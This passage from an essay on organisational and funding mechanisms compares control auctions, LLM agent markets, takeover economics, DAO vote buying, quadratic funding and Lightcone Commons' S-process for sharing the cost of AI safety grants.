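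The tasks were small, and the proof shows that a good equilibrium exists but doesn't show that agents will learn to reach it. The agents also had no balances to limit their bids. An institute couldn't use twins, because it can't hire two identical research directors. If it paid each outgoing actor the next auction's price, the actor would get full credit for their work only if another bidder valued the work as highly as the winner did. In the earlier example, A got credit for the tool because B could use it too.

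### Language models as bidders

In the Hayek machine, one agent owns the whole world at a time. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes "wide" markets, in which agents own separate parts of the world and act in parallel. This is closer to whpearson's idea of dividing an organisation into several resources. The paper also suggests replacing the reward with consumers who bid for the results they want, roughly as stakeholders do in a control market.

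Dividing the world into parts makes prices harder to find, because the value of one part can depend on who controls another. For example, a research budget is worth more to someone who can also hire researchers. Prices that account for this are often too hard to compute, and the proposal assumes a procedure that can compute them.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. All agents in a system run on the same model, but each has its own instructions and a fixed bid. Agents pay rent between tasks, and the system removes any whose balance falls below zero. It replaces them with variations on successful agents and corrected versions of bankrupt ones. Each new agent bids just above its rivals, so it is certain to win once and get a trial. The groups have only 10 to 17 agents, according to John (2026) in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*.

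In the best-known result, a market of agents built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B improved from 15.9% to 57.0% on a set of maths problems. But 57.0% was its best run, and its average of 43.9% was below the 51.9% that the same model scores alone. On questions about company filings, the market averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent.

Qi and colleagues then removed parts of the market to see which mattered on the company questions. Removing the auction lowered the average by only 4.5 points, to 48.0%, while removing the corrected versions of bankrupt agents lowered it to 26.0%, far below the single agent's score. So most of the benefit seems to have come from learning from failures, which an organisation could do without an auction. The experiment also gives little evidence about how well agents can bid, because their bids never change.

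*Why Coase needs Hayek* (Krishnan, 2026) compared three ways of organising language models on 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. In the solo version, one strong model did everything. In the managed version, a lead model split each task among three workers, criticised their answers and revised the result. In the market version, three models chose their own bids for each task, and the system judged the winning model's answer and updated that model's reputation.

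| Arrangement | Average score, out of 10 | Score on reasoning | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 7.2 | 5.1 | $1.69 |
| Managed | 6.7 | 5.2 | $5.33 |
| Market | 7.2 | 7.1 | $1.34 |

The market matched the solo model at about four-fifths of the cost, while the managed team cost four times as much as the market and did worse. But much of the market's lead in reasoning came from one probability problem that only the market solved. There were only five reasoning tasks, so going from 0 to 10 on one of them raises the average by 2 points, which is the whole gap between the market and the solo model. The solo model did best on coding. In 4 of the market's 15 coding runs, no model did the job.

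The models also bid poorly, with some overconfident about what they could do and others underconfident. Krishnan thinks the market did well anyway because another model could try the task after a bad answer. If so, a manager could get much of the same benefit by arranging second attempts without any bidding.

### What programs have that people don't

The programs had a clear reward because the computer could check whether a copied stack of blocks matched the original. Stakeholders who rate a research team have no test as reliable.

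Agents in the Hayek machine can also try out their actions on a copy of the puzzle before they bid, while a research director can't run the next quarter in advance. The agents get far more practice, too. The Hayek machine went through a few hundred thousand puzzles before it could reliably copy 100 blocks. An institute that auctions a team every quarter would hold 40 auctions in ten years.

The agents also have no goals outside the market. An agent that keeps overbidding for control is therefore making a mistake, whereas a person might think the loss was worth it to be in charge.

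The agents also can't form parties, because they have no way to make deals outside the auctions. But this depends on who writes the agents. Miller and Drexler discussed the suggestion that designers could build programs that don't take advantage of one another. They thought this might work when one person or team wrote all the programs, but not in an open system, where programmers would have reasons to exploit each other.

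### The trial that nobody joined

In *Call for participation*, whpearson suggested a few ways to start a trial with people. One was a small organisation of volunteers who would record their bids and payments in a Google spreadsheet. Another was a web app for running a charity with funge, at first using personal funds. whpearson had started on the software alongside a day job but expected to lose focus without other people.

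Readers' main objection was that the organisation had no purpose. whpearson cared about the method and was willing to adopt whichever goal would attract the most participants. This led to the idea of an organisation focused on existential risk, but nobody in the thread took up the offer. One reader rejected whpearson's comparison with voting, arguing that people created democracies because they had a nation to run, not to find out whether voting worked. Other readers found the explanation hard to follow, and one called control markets "totally untested".

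whpearson had expected more enthusiasm from a forum whose members wanted to make individuals more rational, and concluded that they weren't as interested in doing the same for organisations. One reader suggested another explanation, which was that people might care about better organisations but not see how control markets would produce them. The thread gives more support to this view, since several readers offered practical advice.

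The most useful advice was to turn the market into a simple multiplayer browser game, run it many times and compare the results with whpearson's predictions. If that went well, a mock trial lasting a couple of weeks could follow. The game could test what the computer experiments can't, such as whether players form alliances or overbid because they like being in charge. whpearson liked the suggestion, but nobody in the thread reports building the game.

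## What stops someone from buying control and keeping it?

From the start, whpearson admitted that with only one resource, whoever wins the auction controls everything until the next one. A trial with people would have to deal with this problem. A reader asked whether it was actually an advantage. whpearson thought it might be, since dividing power takes extra organising, but also worried that a winner might gut the organisation and take its money.

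A winner could also cancel the next auction, if control of the organisation includes control of the market. whpearson suggested making winners sign a contract not to interfere with the market. Courts would enforce it, as they enforce competition law, though whpearson didn't expect them to be very good at it.

whpearson's main remedy was to put resources such as the budget and hiring under different actors. Some of these resources might earn no feedback at all, which would save stakeholders from having to rate everything. But if hiring earns no feedback, whoever wins it can only lose funge. The only people who bid will be those who want to control hiring for some other reason, and the auction will pick whoever wants it most. Splitting resources also does little good if the actor who holds the budget can pay an ally to bid for hiring.

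### Buying funge with money

Suppose a new actor, E, joins the AI safety institute with the usual 100 funge. E owns shares in an AI company that the research team often criticises, and would like the team to study something else. E expects to earn only 35 funge from ratings, but a quarter in charge is worth another 30 to E, so E bids 65. A bids 60, the amount A would earn, so E wins and pays 60.

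E loses 25 funge a quarter, so E's balance falls to 75 and then to 50, which is too little to outbid A. The market therefore removes E after two quarters, even if nobody knows about the shares.

Now suppose actors can trade funge at $1,000 per unit. E needs 11 more funge to bid 61 in the third quarter, and 25 more in each later quarter. B and C have 100 each and never win anything, so they have good reason to sell. Their 200 funge can keep E in charge through the tenth quarter. In a typical quarter, E pays $25,000 for control that is worth $30,000 to it. The team earns 35 a quarter, whereas A would have earned 60, and E's money goes to B and C instead of the institute.

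whpearson had a different worry about money. Helpers who earn funge can save it and become rivals, so an actor who could turn funge into money would rather pay them in cash. A reader replied that this matters only if the exchange runs one way. Anyone who sells funge for money has found a buyer who gives money for funge, so helpers with cash could buy funge too.

whpearson hadn't thought of that, and at first answered that it depended on having enough actors for someone to sell at a reasonable price. Then whpearson found a way for the exchange to run in only one direction. If a charity auctions control of its donations, the winner pays in funge, which leaves circulation, and gets money to spend. No other actor receives any funge.

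An open market would let helpers become rivals, but it would also let E stay in charge. Banning trade would stop E from buying funge openly, but E could still pay A in cash to stay out of the auction. E would then pay B's bid of 45 instead of 60 and lose only 10 funge a quarter, so E's 100 funge would last six quarters instead of two. The public record would show only that A had stopped bidding. E could also gain funge by paying stakeholders for higher ratings, since each extra point is worth one funge.

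### Half a million auctions

Rivals have stopped bidding against each other in a real second-price auction. Since April 2025, Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has auctioned an "express lane" every minute. The winner's transactions go straight through, while everyone else's wait an extra 200 milliseconds. That head start is valuable to firms that trade on price differences between exchanges.

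Messias and Torres (2025) analysed 494,608 of these auctions in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, whose data now run to April 2026. Three firms won 99.74% of the auctions. Two of them, the trading firms Selini Capital and Wintermute, competed regularly at first. The third, Kairos, buys the lane and resells access to it one transaction at a time.

In February 2026, trades that had always come through Selini and Wintermute began to come through Kairos, which had introduced a service for that kind of trading. Kairos won about 91% of the auctions from 13 February onward. The weekly average price fell to $5.65 a round, from roughly $10–$30 before. When the winner pays the second-highest bid, control becomes cheap once rivals stop bidding, however much it is worth.

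The three firms may have had the most use for the lane, so their share of wins doesn't prove that the auction failed. Bidders also paid with real money, and nobody rated them afterwards. But the fall in price is a bad sign for control markets, because a reseller ended most of the competition without breaking any rules, even though Arbitrum offered control again more than 1,300 times a day.

### Why shareholders may refuse to sell

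Investors have long bought and sold control of companies. In 1965, the legal scholar Henry Manne called this the market for corporate control. *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control* (McChesney, 1999) explains that Manne assumed a badly run company has a low share price. Someone who thinks they can run it better has a reason to buy enough shares to take over, replace the managers and profit when the price rises. The threat of a takeover protects small shareholders who could not remove the managers themselves.

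*Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) identifies a flaw in this argument. Suppose a share is worth $10 now and will be worth $15 after a takeover, and a buyer offers $12. A small shareholder who expects the takeover to succeed would rather free ride on the buyer's work by keeping the share until it is worth $15. If everyone reasons like this, nobody sells for less than $15, and the buyer gains nothing from improving the company.

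Grossman and Hart proposed letting companies write rules into their charters that deny some of the gain to shareholders who don't sell. Bagnoli and Lipman (1985), in *Successful Takeovers without Exclusion*, replied that such rules aren't always necessary, because some shareholders' decisions do affect whether the takeover succeeds. Suppose the company has 100 shares and the buyer needs 51. If exactly 51 are on offer at $12, any seller who backs out stops the takeover and is left with a share worth $10.

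A buyer can put every shareholder in this position by offering slightly more than $10 for all 100 shares, on condition that everyone sells. This works like an assurance contract. Anyone who refuses keeps a $10 share, so they may as well accept, and the buyer gets almost the whole $5 gain on each share. But in a company with 50,000 shareholders, somebody is bound not to reply, and the offer would then lapse.

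Free riding doesn't prevent all takeovers, but it is less clear whether takeovers improve management. McChesney thought later research had largely supported Manne's view that share prices reflect how well managers perform. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the evidence on mergers, concludes that the market for corporate control produces "no meaningful benefits at all".

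A control market avoids Grossman and Hart's problem because a challenger doesn't need anyone to sell. When A's term ends, B can win the auction whether or not A agrees. But someone who takes over a company owns a large part of it and loses money if they run it badly, while E has no such stake in the institute and loses only funge.

### Votes without ownership

Control can also be separate from ownership in companies and DAOs. Most DAOs give each token one vote, so people can borrow tokens, vote with them and return them. Lawyers call this empty voting, because the voter doesn't gain or lose with the token's price. As Strnad points out, someone who has bet on the price falling can profit by voting for proposals that damage the DAO. Strnad cites Justin Sun's 2020 takeover of the blockchain Steem as a real case of empty voting.

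Some businesses now sell votes. Token holders can hand their voting rights to LobbyFi, which sells them for one proposal at a time, at a fixed price or by auction, according to DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reported a sale at about $1.50 per $1,000 of tokens. Schiarizzi, who benefited from the votes, hadn't asked for them and called vote buying "underpriced and risky". LobbyFi disagreed that it was a security risk, saying it discloses which votes are for sale and at what price.

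Votes are probably cheap because nobody expects their own decision to matter, which is also why shareholders refuse to sell. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, notes that people with few votes have little influence and little to lose if an attack succeeds. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) counters that bribing many small holders takes large-scale coordination. But software can now do the coordinating, as it does on the vote marketplace Votium.

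Buying votes doesn't always help whoever is already in charge. *Voters' Preferences and the Willingness to Pay for Voting Rights* (Rossello, Balietti and colleagues, 2026) found that voters who opposed the status quo would pay significantly more for voting power. Still, several studies reviewed in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) found that a few holders have most of the votes. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* warns that large holders can buy enough tokens to swing votes in ways that benefit them in the short term and harm everyone else.

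### Charging people to keep control

One way to stop people from holding on to something is to tax them on a price they set themselves. The owner names a price, pays tax on it and has to sell to anyone who offers that much. An owner who names a low price saves tax but risks having to sell for too little. Strnad describes a proposal by Posner and Weyl to tax many kinds of property this way.

Suppose the right to run the research team is worth 200 funge to A, and the tax is 10% of the named price each quarter. Naming 210 instead of 200 costs A 1 more in tax each quarter, and brings in 10 more if somebody buys. If the chance of a buyer each quarter is 10%, these roughly cancel out, and A does best by naming the true value, 200. A should name a lower price to save tax if buyers are rarer than that, and a higher one if they are more common.

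A depreciating licence is a similar idea. The institute could auction the licence to run the team every quarter, but let the current holder keep it by paying only 10% of the price. A new winner would pay the full price, with 90% going to the outgoing holder. In whpearson's design, the licence loses all its value each quarter, so the holder has to buy it again at full price. In the Hayek machine, it loses nothing, because the winner pays the full price to the previous owner.

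A depreciating licence would encourage work whose benefits come later. Earlier, A had no reason to build a tool that lowered feedback by 10 points this quarter and raised it by 20 next quarter for whoever was in charge. Now the tool also raises the licence's price by 20. If A loses the licence, A receives 18 more for it. If A keeps it, A earns 20 more and pays 2 more, so either way A gains 18 after giving up 10.

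But it can entrench someone like E when bidders have little to spend. Suppose E holds the licence and nobody else has more than 100 funge. E bids 101 and pays a tenth of the best rival bid, so at most 10. E earns 35 in feedback, so E's balance grows by at least 25 a quarter. A would earn 60 but can't bid more than 100 without a loan. E could also keep the licence under the tax by naming a price of 101. whpearson's rules gave A no reason to build the tool, but they removed E in six months.

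### Strnad's auctions, step by step

Strnad's control auctions use real money and are meant for DAOs whose tokens trade publicly. Suppose a DAO has a million tokens worth $10 each.

1. Anyone can start an auction at any time by making a bid. A bidder who owns no tokens claims that their plan will raise the price to $15, which would add $5 million in value. They ask for $1 million of that to cover their costs.
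2. The bidder puts up the money in advance. This includes $2 million to buy tokens and a deposit of slightly more than $4 million to back up the promise. They may need a further deposit to deter them from wrecking the DAO.
3. The best bid is the one that leaves the most added value for the other token holders. Here that is $5 million − $1 million = $4 million.
4. The other holders have to sell the winner a fifth of their tokens at the old price. The winner gets 200,000 tokens for $2 million and will make $1 million on them if the price reaches $15.
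5. The DAO's software gives the winner 600,001 extra votes, just enough for a majority. These votes are temporary.
6. The winner's control ends when the price has stayed at $15 for long enough, when somebody else wins a new auction, or when time runs out. If the price is only $12 when time runs out, the other holders receive the missing $3 on each of their 800,000 tokens, or $2.4 million, from the deposit.

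The forced sale avoids Grossman and Hart's problem because holders can't hold out for $15. The deposit addresses another kind of free riding that *Activism and Takeovers* describes, in which an investor pays to improve a company and passive shareholders enjoy most of the gain. For every dollar the price falls short of $15, the winner loses $800,000 from the deposit and $200,000 on their own tokens. They would lose the same $1 million if they owned the whole DAO.

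Owning most of the tokens no longer guarantees control, since a challenger with no tokens can start an auction and win. Someone who wanted control for private reasons, as E does, could still overbid on purpose, but would have to pay the other holders for the shortfall. At the institute, the funge that E loses disappears, and nobody is compensated for a badly run research team.

The bidder in the example needs more than $6 million in cash to run a $10 million organisation for a while, so these auctions aren't open to everyone. The design also works only if the token price reflects what the organisation is worth. Strnad thinks a charity could meet this condition, because people who like its work would pay more for its tokens. That seems doubtful for safety research, because people can benefit from a published test without owning any tokens.

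### Shares in an AGI company

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) applies share ownership to the question of who should control the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could transform the economy and national security. In Bostrom's model, one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. Bostrom set out the idea so that people could compare it with others, and isn't very confident in it.

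Bostrom gives three main reasons for the model. Property law is well established and may hold up better than a new institution. Influential people who own shares will have a reason to oppose a government seizure of the company. Rival countries could also share in the profits and decisions, which might make them a little less eager to race. Bostrom suggests limiting any one country's holdings, perhaps to 20%, to stop it from dominating. The host government could still block dangerous products.

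Poor people would have very little influence if control depended on owning shares, but Bostrom argues that they'd have even less if the US nationalised AGI development, since that would exclude almost 96% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates 0.96 for nationalisation, even if all Americans had an equal say, and 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world.

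That is a fairly small difference, and it could disappear if some shares carry more votes. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares have one vote each and founders' shares might have 1,000. If everyone else held ordinary shares, founders with 1% of the shares would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but founders would have to agree to that.

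One LessWrong reader objected that Bostrom's model would reward people who had made a catastrophe more likely. This reader had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, at a valuation of $1 billion, to avoid encouraging another AI company. Under the model, those who did invest would keep a huge fortune and possibly a great deal of influence. The reader also recalled that a fund manager would have held the voting rights, so investors would have owned part of the company without getting a vote in what it did.

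One reader replied that ordinary capitalism rarely links rewards to existential risk either, and that governments shouldn't confiscate what people earned under the existing rules, but could tax very large gains more heavily. Higher taxes would reduce the founders' wealth but might not reduce their votes. Another reader suggested that the main owners sign a contract to give up some of their power, which would take effect only if the others signed too.

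### Rules that aren't for sale

Nathan Schneider argues in *Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance* that economic rules need political limits. Schneider studied blockchain projects that use financial incentives to guide behavior. In most of them, people with more tokens have more power, which they can use to become richer. The projects also tend to ignore harm to outsiders, such as pollution from Bitcoin's electricity use.

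Ordinary companies have the same faults, since more shares usually mean more votes. But they operate under laws on pollution, competition and workers' rights, made by governments that also answer to people who own no shares. Schneider wants blockchain projects to work similarly, with people deciding the basic rules as equals and markets operating within those rules. Cooperatives, which give each member one vote, are one model.

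In March 2021, for example, token holders in a project called The Graph voted on a technical change that might have favoured one group of users over others. Of the tokens cast, 99.72% were in favour. A council with members from the project's main groups then delayed the change to consider concerns raised since the vote, and adopted it a few days later.

Giving each person one vote is hard on a blockchain because one user can pretend to be many. This would be much less of a problem at the institute because it could check who its stakeholders are. It could also keep a small board outside the market, with the power to ban E for secretly paying A to stay out. The board would choose the stakeholders and set the auction rules, so that no actor could buy control of either. whpearson had hoped to improve on boards of trustees, and this design would bring one back, though the board wouldn't have to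 decide who runs the research team each quarter.

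## How can funders who want the same work share its cost?

An auction can settle who runs a research team, but somebody still has to pay its salaries. Funders who all want the team to exist would each rather the others paid. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, the home page of a new funding platform, contrasts donors with investors, who want to invest first because early investors get the most equity per dollar. Donors want to give last because the more the others cover, the more they have left for causes that only they care about.

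### A bonus for pledging

An assurance contract reduces the risk of committing money first. In the earlier example, ten funders each valued a $100,000 project at $15,000. Suppose each can pledge $10,000, which is collected only if all ten pledge. Then no funder can lose money on a project that never starts, or benefit from the project without paying. But a funder who expects someone else to drop out has no reason to pledge, because the project would fail either way. If all ten expect this, nobody pledges and the project fails.

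The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). The organiser promises that if the contract fails, everyone who pledged will get a bonus. With a bonus of $500, a funder faces these results:

| What the other nine do | If the funder pledges | If the funder doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All nine pledge | Gains $5,000 | Gains nothing |
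| At least one doesn't pledge | Gains $500 | Gains nothing |

Pledging is better in both cases, so a funder doesn't have to guess what the others will do. All ten pledge, the project goes ahead, and the organiser pays no bonuses. If the organiser has misjudged the funders, the most the organiser can lose is 9 × $500 = $4,500. Tabarrok imagined entrepreneurs offering such contracts for profit. Here, an entrepreneur could ask each funder for $10,400 and keep the extra $4,000.

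The argument holds only if the contract requires all ten funders to pledge. One foundation with a slow board can then make the contract fail, just as one shareholder who doesn't respond can block a takeover offer that requires everyone to sell. If the organiser accepts nine pledges, the tenth funder can free ride again.

The organiser also has to know roughly what the project is worth to each funder. Someone who pledges $10,000 but values the project at only $8,000 loses $2,000 if it goes ahead and gains a $500 bonus if it doesn't. That funder has reason to pledge just for the bonus if they think the chance of failure is above 80%, but they take the loss if they misjudge what the other funders will do.

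Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas tested refund bonuses in the laboratory for *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021). They found that bonuses could raise the share of campaigns that succeeded by 50% or more, for example from 40 in 100 to 60 in 100. Paying the bonus only to people who pledged early worked as well as paying everyone and cost less. The scheme could pay for itself even after counting the bonuses paid on failed campaigns.

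That is good evidence that bonuses help people coordinate. But in this kind of experiment, the experimenters tell participants what each project is worth to them. A funder of safety research has to work that out, and $500 won't persuade a foundation that has doubts about the research.

### Matching many small gifts

An assurance contract needs an organiser to decide in advance how much each person should pay. Quadratic funding lets people give what they like and then adds money from a matching fund. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl set out the rule in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019). If n people give c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

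F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If nine donors give $100 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 9 × 10 = 90, so the project receives 90² = $8,100. The donors provide $900 of that and the matching fund provides the other $7,200. A single gift of $900 has a square root of 30, so the project receives 30² = $900, with no match.

The rule favours the nine donors because each can free ride on the other eight, while the single donor has nobody to free ride on. If one of the nine gives another dollar, the project gets about $9 more, so each donor will keep giving until another dollar for the project is worth only a ninth of a dollar to them. At that point, the project's last dollar is worth 9 × 1/9 = $1 to the nine together, which equals its cost. Economists consider a public good to have the right amount of money when these two amounts are equal.

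The result is the same when donors give different amounts. An extra dollar from donor i adds (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ dollars to the project, so donor i stops giving when the project's last dollar is worth √cᵢ/(√c₁ + … + √cₙ) dollars to them. These fractions add up to 1, so the last dollar is worth one dollar to all the donors combined.

The proof assumes a matching fund that never runs out and costs the donors nothing. Real funds are limited, so organisers usually scale the matches down. If the fund can cover only a quarter of each match, the project with nine donors receives $900 + $1,800 = $2,700, and another dollar from one of them brings in about $3 instead of $9. Each donor then stops giving when an extra dollar of project funding is worth a third of a dollar to them, or $3 to all nine together. The project is underfunded, because that extra dollar would still cost only $1. And because the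 fund is fixed, every dollar of matching that one project attracts comes from the others.

The rule also depends on each account belonging to a different person who acts alone. If someone divides $900 equally among n accounts, the project receives n × $900. That is $8,100 with nine accounts, and would be $81,000 with ninety if the fund had enough money. Real people can collude to get the same result. The head of a project could give eight friends $100 each to donate back, donate another $100 personally, and collect the full match.

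Gitcoin, a platform that mostly supports open-source software for the Ethereum blockchain, has run quadratic rounds since 2019 and has faced all of these problems. Its matching pools are limited, so it scales matches down to fit. It built Gitcoin Passport, which scores each account on the evidence that a distinct person is behind it. It has also used versions of the formula that give less matching when donors tend to support the same projects.

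That last change makes it harder for a ring of friends to collude, but it would also penalise an honest group with similar tastes. AI safety researchers who all admire the same five organisations would look a lot like a ring. Quadratic funding is also designed for large numbers of donors, while most of the money for AI safety comes from a handful of very large ones, who can simply compare lists of what they want to fund.

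### How the S-process divides a bill

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has for years used a method called the S-process to share costs among funders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been its largest funder. Funders and evaluators (SFF calls the evaluators recommenders) estimate how much good a further dollar would do at each organisation, and software turns their estimates into grants.

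Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, helped write the software. SFF and a programme called Lightspeed Grants have used it to distribute more than $100 million. In July 2026, Lightcone's chief executive, Oliver Habryka, launched Lightcone Commons to open the method to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year.

Each participant writes a funding order, the order in which they would spend money if nobody else were giving. A funder might put the first $50,000 for project X at the top, then $100,000 for project Y, then another $50,000 for X, because X's second $50,000 would do less good than its first. With a budget of $120,000, this funder gives X $50,000 and Y $70,000. If another participant also wants X and covers $25,000 of its first $50,000, the $25,000 saved goes to Y, which now gets $95,000, and the funder doesn't have to make a new decision.

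Funders can also name evaluators in their orders. A funder might follow one evaluator for the first $500,000, split the next $500,000 between that evaluator and a second one, and give nothing beyond that. The evaluators for round one included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and Habryka. Habryka estimated that a funder who brings a trusted evaluator could finish in two or three hours, while choosing among unfamiliar evaluators would take about ten hours and choosing projects directly about fifty.

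When several evaluators want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets for the round. Suppose one evaluator is allocating $900,000 and another $300,000, and both want a project to receive $40,000 in total. The first pays $30,000 and the second $10,000. Because sharing costs lets each evaluator support more projects, Lightcone Commons tells evaluators to list more than their own budget would cover.

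Funders pay 5% on top of each grant. Evaluators get 2% of the money given on their recommendations, and the platform keeps 3%. On a $20 million round, that is up to $400,000 for the evaluators and $600,000 for the platform, though the largest funders pay a lower rate. An evaluator earns 2% whether the project succeeds or fails. Good judgement raises their pay only if funders notice it and give more money on their recommendations next time.

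Until the round closes, funders can change their budgets or leave. If one changes something, the rest can respond. The round closes only when every funder has approved their own grants, and nobody can veto a grant that another funder wants to make. Funders then have two months to send the money, and Lightcone Commons permanently bars anyone who doesn't.

### When it pays to hide

Suppose a funder with a budget of $3 million wants a project to have $100,000, and a funder with a budget of $1 million wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. Only the smaller funder wants the project to have more than $100,000, so it pays the remaining $50,000. Each funder pays $75,000 in total, which is 2.5% of the larger budget and 7.5% of the smaller.

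The smaller funder can save $25,000 by pretending not to care about the project until the larger one has covered the first $100,000, then adding the last $50,000. The larger funder could gain even more from the same trick.

| | Larger funder pays | Smaller funder pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| The smaller hides its interest in the first $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
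| The larger hides its interest | $0 | $150,000 |
| Both hide and wait | $0 | $0 |

In the last case, the project gets no funding, and the two funders are in the same position as the ten funders were before anyone offered them a contract.

In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and has been an SFF evaluator four times, says he thinks people can game the S-process to some extent, but not without making it obvious. A funder who first shows interest in a project just after someone else has paid for it will attract attention, and the other funder can still change its own order. He also thinks SFF is unusually good at getting people to play fair and shutting out those who don't.

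That probably works while most of the funders know one another. It may work less well if hundreds of newly rich AI company employees join, as the platform's operators hope, since they won't have a reputation with the group to lose.

The larger funder could also pay less by bringing only $1 million into the round and giving away the other $2 million privately. The two funders would then split the first $100,000 equally, so the larger would pay $50,000 instead of $75,000 and the smaller would pay $100,000 in all. The larger funder wouldn't have to hide its interest in anything. It has many innocent reasons to keep some of its giving off the platform, so nobody could tell whether it was trying to shift costs to the smaller funder.

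Lightcone Commons describes the splitting rule as imperfect but "good enough", and stresses that it is flexible. The alternative for a funder is often an awkward series of calls to find out who else is giving and how much.

### Ten million dollars on one condition

Habryka expected round one to distribute $15–25 million. The tentative list of funders at the launch was:

| Funder | Planned amount |
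|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| An anonymous donor | at least $3 million |
| A second anonymous donor | at least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2 million |
| Two named individuals | about $300,000 together |

Tallinn's pledge is a kind of assurance contract. The other pledges on the list total $14.3 million, well over his threshold, and his $10 million brings the round to $24.3 million. Without the $5 million from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, the others would have totaled only $9.3 million and Tallinn's condition would have failed. The round would then have lost both pledges, or $15 million.

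A condition like this gives the others a strong reason to join if they believe Tallinn would stick to it. But if they had stopped at $9 million, he might still have wanted to fund many of the same projects, and could have done so through SFF. The condition adds money to AI safety only if Tallinn would otherwise have kept the $10 million or spent it on something else.

Together, Tallinn and Moskovitz account for about 62% of the list, and both are among the funders Chen suspects are heavily exposed to AI. Sharing a project's cost protects it when one funder loses interest, but helps much less when the biggest funders lose money at the same time.

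Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants. Under its rules, every funder who stayed to the end must have approved their share. So funders with different priorities agreed on who would pay for what, which is the part of the problem the S-process is meant to solve. It will take longer to find out whether they picked good projects.

Outsiders may find it difficult to check past funding decisions. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders choose whether to publish their grants, and evaluators choose whether to publish their funding orders. An evaluator whose choices turned out badly has an obvious reason to keep them private. SFF, by contrast, has published its recommendations for more than six years.

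### Nine minutes an application

SFF's evaluators have a longer record with the S-process, and its latest round strained them. Mowshowitz had over 200 applications to consider in 2026, even after SFF filtered out those without an initial endorsement. SFF expects evaluators to spend about 30 hours on a round, which allows about nine minutes per application if they spend none of that time in meetings or writing up their views.

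Mowshowitz has consistently spent more than the expected hours, sometimes several times more. He already knew many of the 2026 applicants but still felt short of time, and he thought the process was "clearly breaking down". He also wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that in the two previous rounds he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

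He still supports the S-process. The 2026 round had better tools, more money and much better projects than earlier ones, and he would have been happy for his choices to receive far more money than was available. He mainly complained that SFF asked evaluators to engage with every application several times.

Lightcone Commons dropped that requirement. Evaluators can ignore anything outside their field, and Mowshowitz planned to do so. This should give them more than nine minutes for each application they do read. But an unusual project might fall outside everybody's field. Then the only people sure to read it are the platform's own screeners, who rate each application from one to five stars before the evaluators see it. One reader of the launch post asked how much those ratings would affect where the money goes.

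Habryka also has a good deal of influence. He personally selects any evaluator a funder hasn't brought in, recommends grants himself, and can remove a funder if the round gets stuck. He can't spend a funder's money without their consent, but new funders will mostly choose from evaluators he has picked. His choices therefore influence their grants, just as the founders of a control market shape its goals by choosing the stakeholders.

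Another reader calculated that applicants could wait up to five months for an answer, and worried that this was too slow. Habryka replied that only the first round had a fixed pool of applications, so later waits would average about two months. He hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut the wait to two or three weeks. The platform also lets some people spend money on urgent projects without waiting for the round.

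### Giving other people a budget

A funder on Lightcone Commons can give a trusted person, called a direct grantor, a budget to spend immediately. Suppose a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates $30,000 to it. The first $10,000 of that goes back into the grantor's budget, and the project gets the other $20,000. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller.

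The platform gives more money to grantors whose grants turned out very well and refunds part of the cost when a project narrowly missed the cut. This encourages grantors to take a chance on a project that needs money now, because they don't use up their budget each time they are right.

Regranting means giving someone else a budget to make grants. Manifund (2026), a funding platform that has also tested impact certificates, has run an AI safety regranting programme every year since 2023. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, an average of about $154,000 each. Many of them had other jobs, some at AI companies.

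Manifund's best argument for using part-timers is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional's last $100,000. Nearly everyone in the field knows a few good projects that nobody else has noticed, but a full-time grantmaker soon funds theirs and has to turn to less familiar ones. Some of the unnoticed projects are also so small that a professional responsible for $17 million a year could hardly spend long on them. In October 2023, the regrantor Joel Becker gave Rob Long $7,200, enough for him to spend five weeks working on AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

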